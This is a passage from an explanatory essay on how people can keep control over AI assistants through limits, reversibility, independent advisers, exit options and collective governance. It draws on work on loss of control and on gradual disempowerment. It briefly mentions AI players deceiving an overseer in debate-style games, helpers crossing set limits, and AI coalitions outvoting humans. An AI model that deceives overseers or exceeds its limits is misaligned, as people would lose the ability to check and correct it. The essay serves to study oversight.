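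The stronger side in these games was trying to deceive the overseer. A well-meaning helper doesn't hide its mistakes and may point them out if asked, so Amina should have a better chance of catching them. But she can't tell from these games how much better, because all the players were AI systems. She also may not know that her helper means well until she has overseen it for some time.

### Aims and limits

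A person can't check every step taken by a faster and better-informed helper, but she might keep control by setting its aims and limits and leaving the steps to it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) support this by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. They argue that a person can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For example, Amina can let a helper choose her electricity supplier and still control how she lives.

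Their definition also explains why success isn't enough for control. Amina's assistant guaranteed her deposit whatever she did, so reaching it didn't show that she was in control.

According to Chin and colleagues, control has four requirements. A person must be able to set goals and change them later. She needs a working loop in which she senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. She needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Everything that acts for her must have goals close enough to her own. A helper can supply most of the capacity and much of the sensing. But if it is also the only source of reports on its own work, she will learn that something has gone wrong only when the helper notices and tells her.

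With this approach, Amina therefore has to know roughly what she wants, turn that into limits a machine can follow, and look at the results often enough to change course. She doesn't have to understand each transaction. A limit such as "spend no more than $500 a month without asking" is easy to check against a bank statement, while "don't take foolish risks" leaves the assistant to decide what is foolish.

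The helper also has to stay within the limits it is given. A developer can test for this before releasing its system, but an individual customer may discover a breach only when she checks her accounts. Where possible, then, a limit should be one the helper cannot cross, such as a cap that the bank enforces, and not only an instruction that the helper usually follows.

### Actions she can undo

Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can reverse the decision later at a cost. The principal overrules the agent only when the mistake is worse than the cost of undoing it. If reversing a share purchase costs Amina $200 in fees, she will let stand any mistake that loses her less than $200. The cost of reversal therefore determines how much freedom her assistant has in practice, and lowering it gives her more control without giving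 her more decisions to check.

A person can undo a helper's mistake only if she notices it in time, but noticing a mistake is easier than foreseeing it. Many people who couldn't evaluate an insurance policy in advance can tell when a claim has failed. By then it may be too late, so undoing mistakes works best when results appear quickly. For decisions she can't reverse, such as selling her home or agreeing to surgery, she would do better to require the helper to get her approval first. If she limits approval to these few decisions, she may have time to review them properly.

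A series of reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. Amina could go back to managing her own finances in any month, but after ten years she may have lost the skill and closed the accounts she used. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. A household could test this by running its finances without the assistant for a month.

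### A second adviser

An independent adviser weakens the power of whoever drafts the options. In the renovation example, if a second assistant shows Amina a $10,000 plan, she can reject the $20,000 one without being left with nothing. She can prefer the cheaper plan without knowing anything about building, as long as she can trust that both plans describe the work accurately.

The second adviser can also look for mistakes. Suppose each of two systems misses one bad proposal in ten. If their errors are independent, they both miss a bad proposal only 1% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 10%. Two assistants built on the same model may make nearly the same errors, and a second one that reads only the first one's summary misses whatever the summary left out. The second adviser should therefore gather its own information and propose its own options.

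When the advisers disagree, Amina has to judge between them or find someone who can. She has little time, but she can at least use their disagreements to see which decisions deserve her attention. She may be tempted to add a third system to settle the disputes. This can improve the decisions, but it leaves her with nothing to do except accept them.

### Being able to leave

Romer and Rosenthal's result about fallbacks shows that being able to leave a helper is valuable even to someone who never leaves. The better Amina could do without her assistant, the fewer of its proposals she has to accept. When she could get an $8,000 renovation without the assistant, the most expensive plan she would approve fell from $20,000 to $12,000, although her veto had not changed.

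To leave the assistant, a person needs access to her own records, enough money and time to switch, and either another helper or the skills to manage alone for a while. If relying on the assistant has weakened those skills, she is less able to manage without it, which makes its proposals harder to refuse. She then has less bargaining power, even though she still has a contractual right to cancel at any time.

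A person who is unhappy with her AI assistant is usually better off switching to another one than doing everything herself, so competition between developers helps even people who would never go without AI. Competition helps less if every available assistant has the same faults, or if only the old one knows the history of her affairs. Leaving also doesn't reverse what the assistant has already done, and someone who can only threaten to leave can't easily correct small things.

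### Does a loyal helper for each person protect everyone?

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that even if every person controlled a loyal helper, people together might still lose control of their society. He also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which itself recommends developing AI delegates to speak for people.

Kulveit's first reason is that companies and states will have AI too, and can pay for more of it. A large company can already hire a better legal team than a person suing it can. But today both sides think with human brains, so she may still outwit the company's best lawyer. He expects her cheap assistant to lose against the company's most powerful model, running for as long as the company wants.

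The other reason is coordination. Companies are poor at thinking as a unit because they have to split the work among many people, who lose information and slow one another down. AI systems that all serve one company could share everything and follow one plan. Assistants that serve a million people have to pursue each person's goals, so they may struggle to act together even if each is as capable as the company's systems.

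*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) separates the problem of controlling one's own agent from the problem of getting agents to cooperate. In its example, two driverless cars can each take the motorway or the beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2. If both choose the same route, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would get 4 on average, so the passengers are worse off than they could be even though their cars are perfectly loyal.

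Control over the agenda also does more damage in a group. A person deciding alone can refuse any change that she thinks makes her worse off, but a member of a group that decides by majority can be outvoted. Suppose three neighbours have $40 each in a common fund, and a manager who wants the money for a garden can put any division to a vote. She first proposes $41, $41 and nothing, with $38 for the garden, and the first two neighbours accept. Next she proposes $42, nothing and $1, which the first and third accept. Then she proposes nothing, $1 and $2, which the second and third accept, and the garden has $117. Even neighbours who foresaw this might not be able to prevent it. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that in many settings a person who can keep making proposals gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the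 starting point, even when the voters think ahead.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring people's collective control by looking at decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. On a committee of five that decides by majority, every decisive coalition includes at least one person if two members are AI systems, but three AI systems could settle everything without the people. In the worst case in their model, one small coalition decides every question. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and the military. A minimum number of people would not by itself preserve human control on a committee that chooses only among options an AI system drafted, so the rule would also have to cover who may add options.

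Kulveit's prediction that the weaker representative will lose is uncertain, since he himself says that nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining. He also accepts that personal representatives help to some extent, and mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt recommends them as one of the best approaches. Such assistants might make coordination easier. Ten thousand tenants can't easily negotiate a common position with a landlord, but their assistants might do it in an afternoon. A person's representative also may not have to be as capable as the company's, since someone with a strong legal case needs only enough skill to present it.

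One could also reply that companies and states belong to people, who can direct them through shares and votes. But formal and real authority differ here too, as in Aghion and Tirole's own example of shareholders who can't control their board. Shareholders and voters would need to be informed and organised enough to use their right to decide, and loyal assistants could help them with both.

Kulveit thinks people will need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. Such a state could limit what powerful companies do with AI and give citizens ways to act together that their assistants can't provide. But the state would itself be a helper far more capable than any citizen, so citizens would need rival parties to propose alternatives, courts that can stop it, and elections that can remove it while they can still govern without its current leaders or machines.
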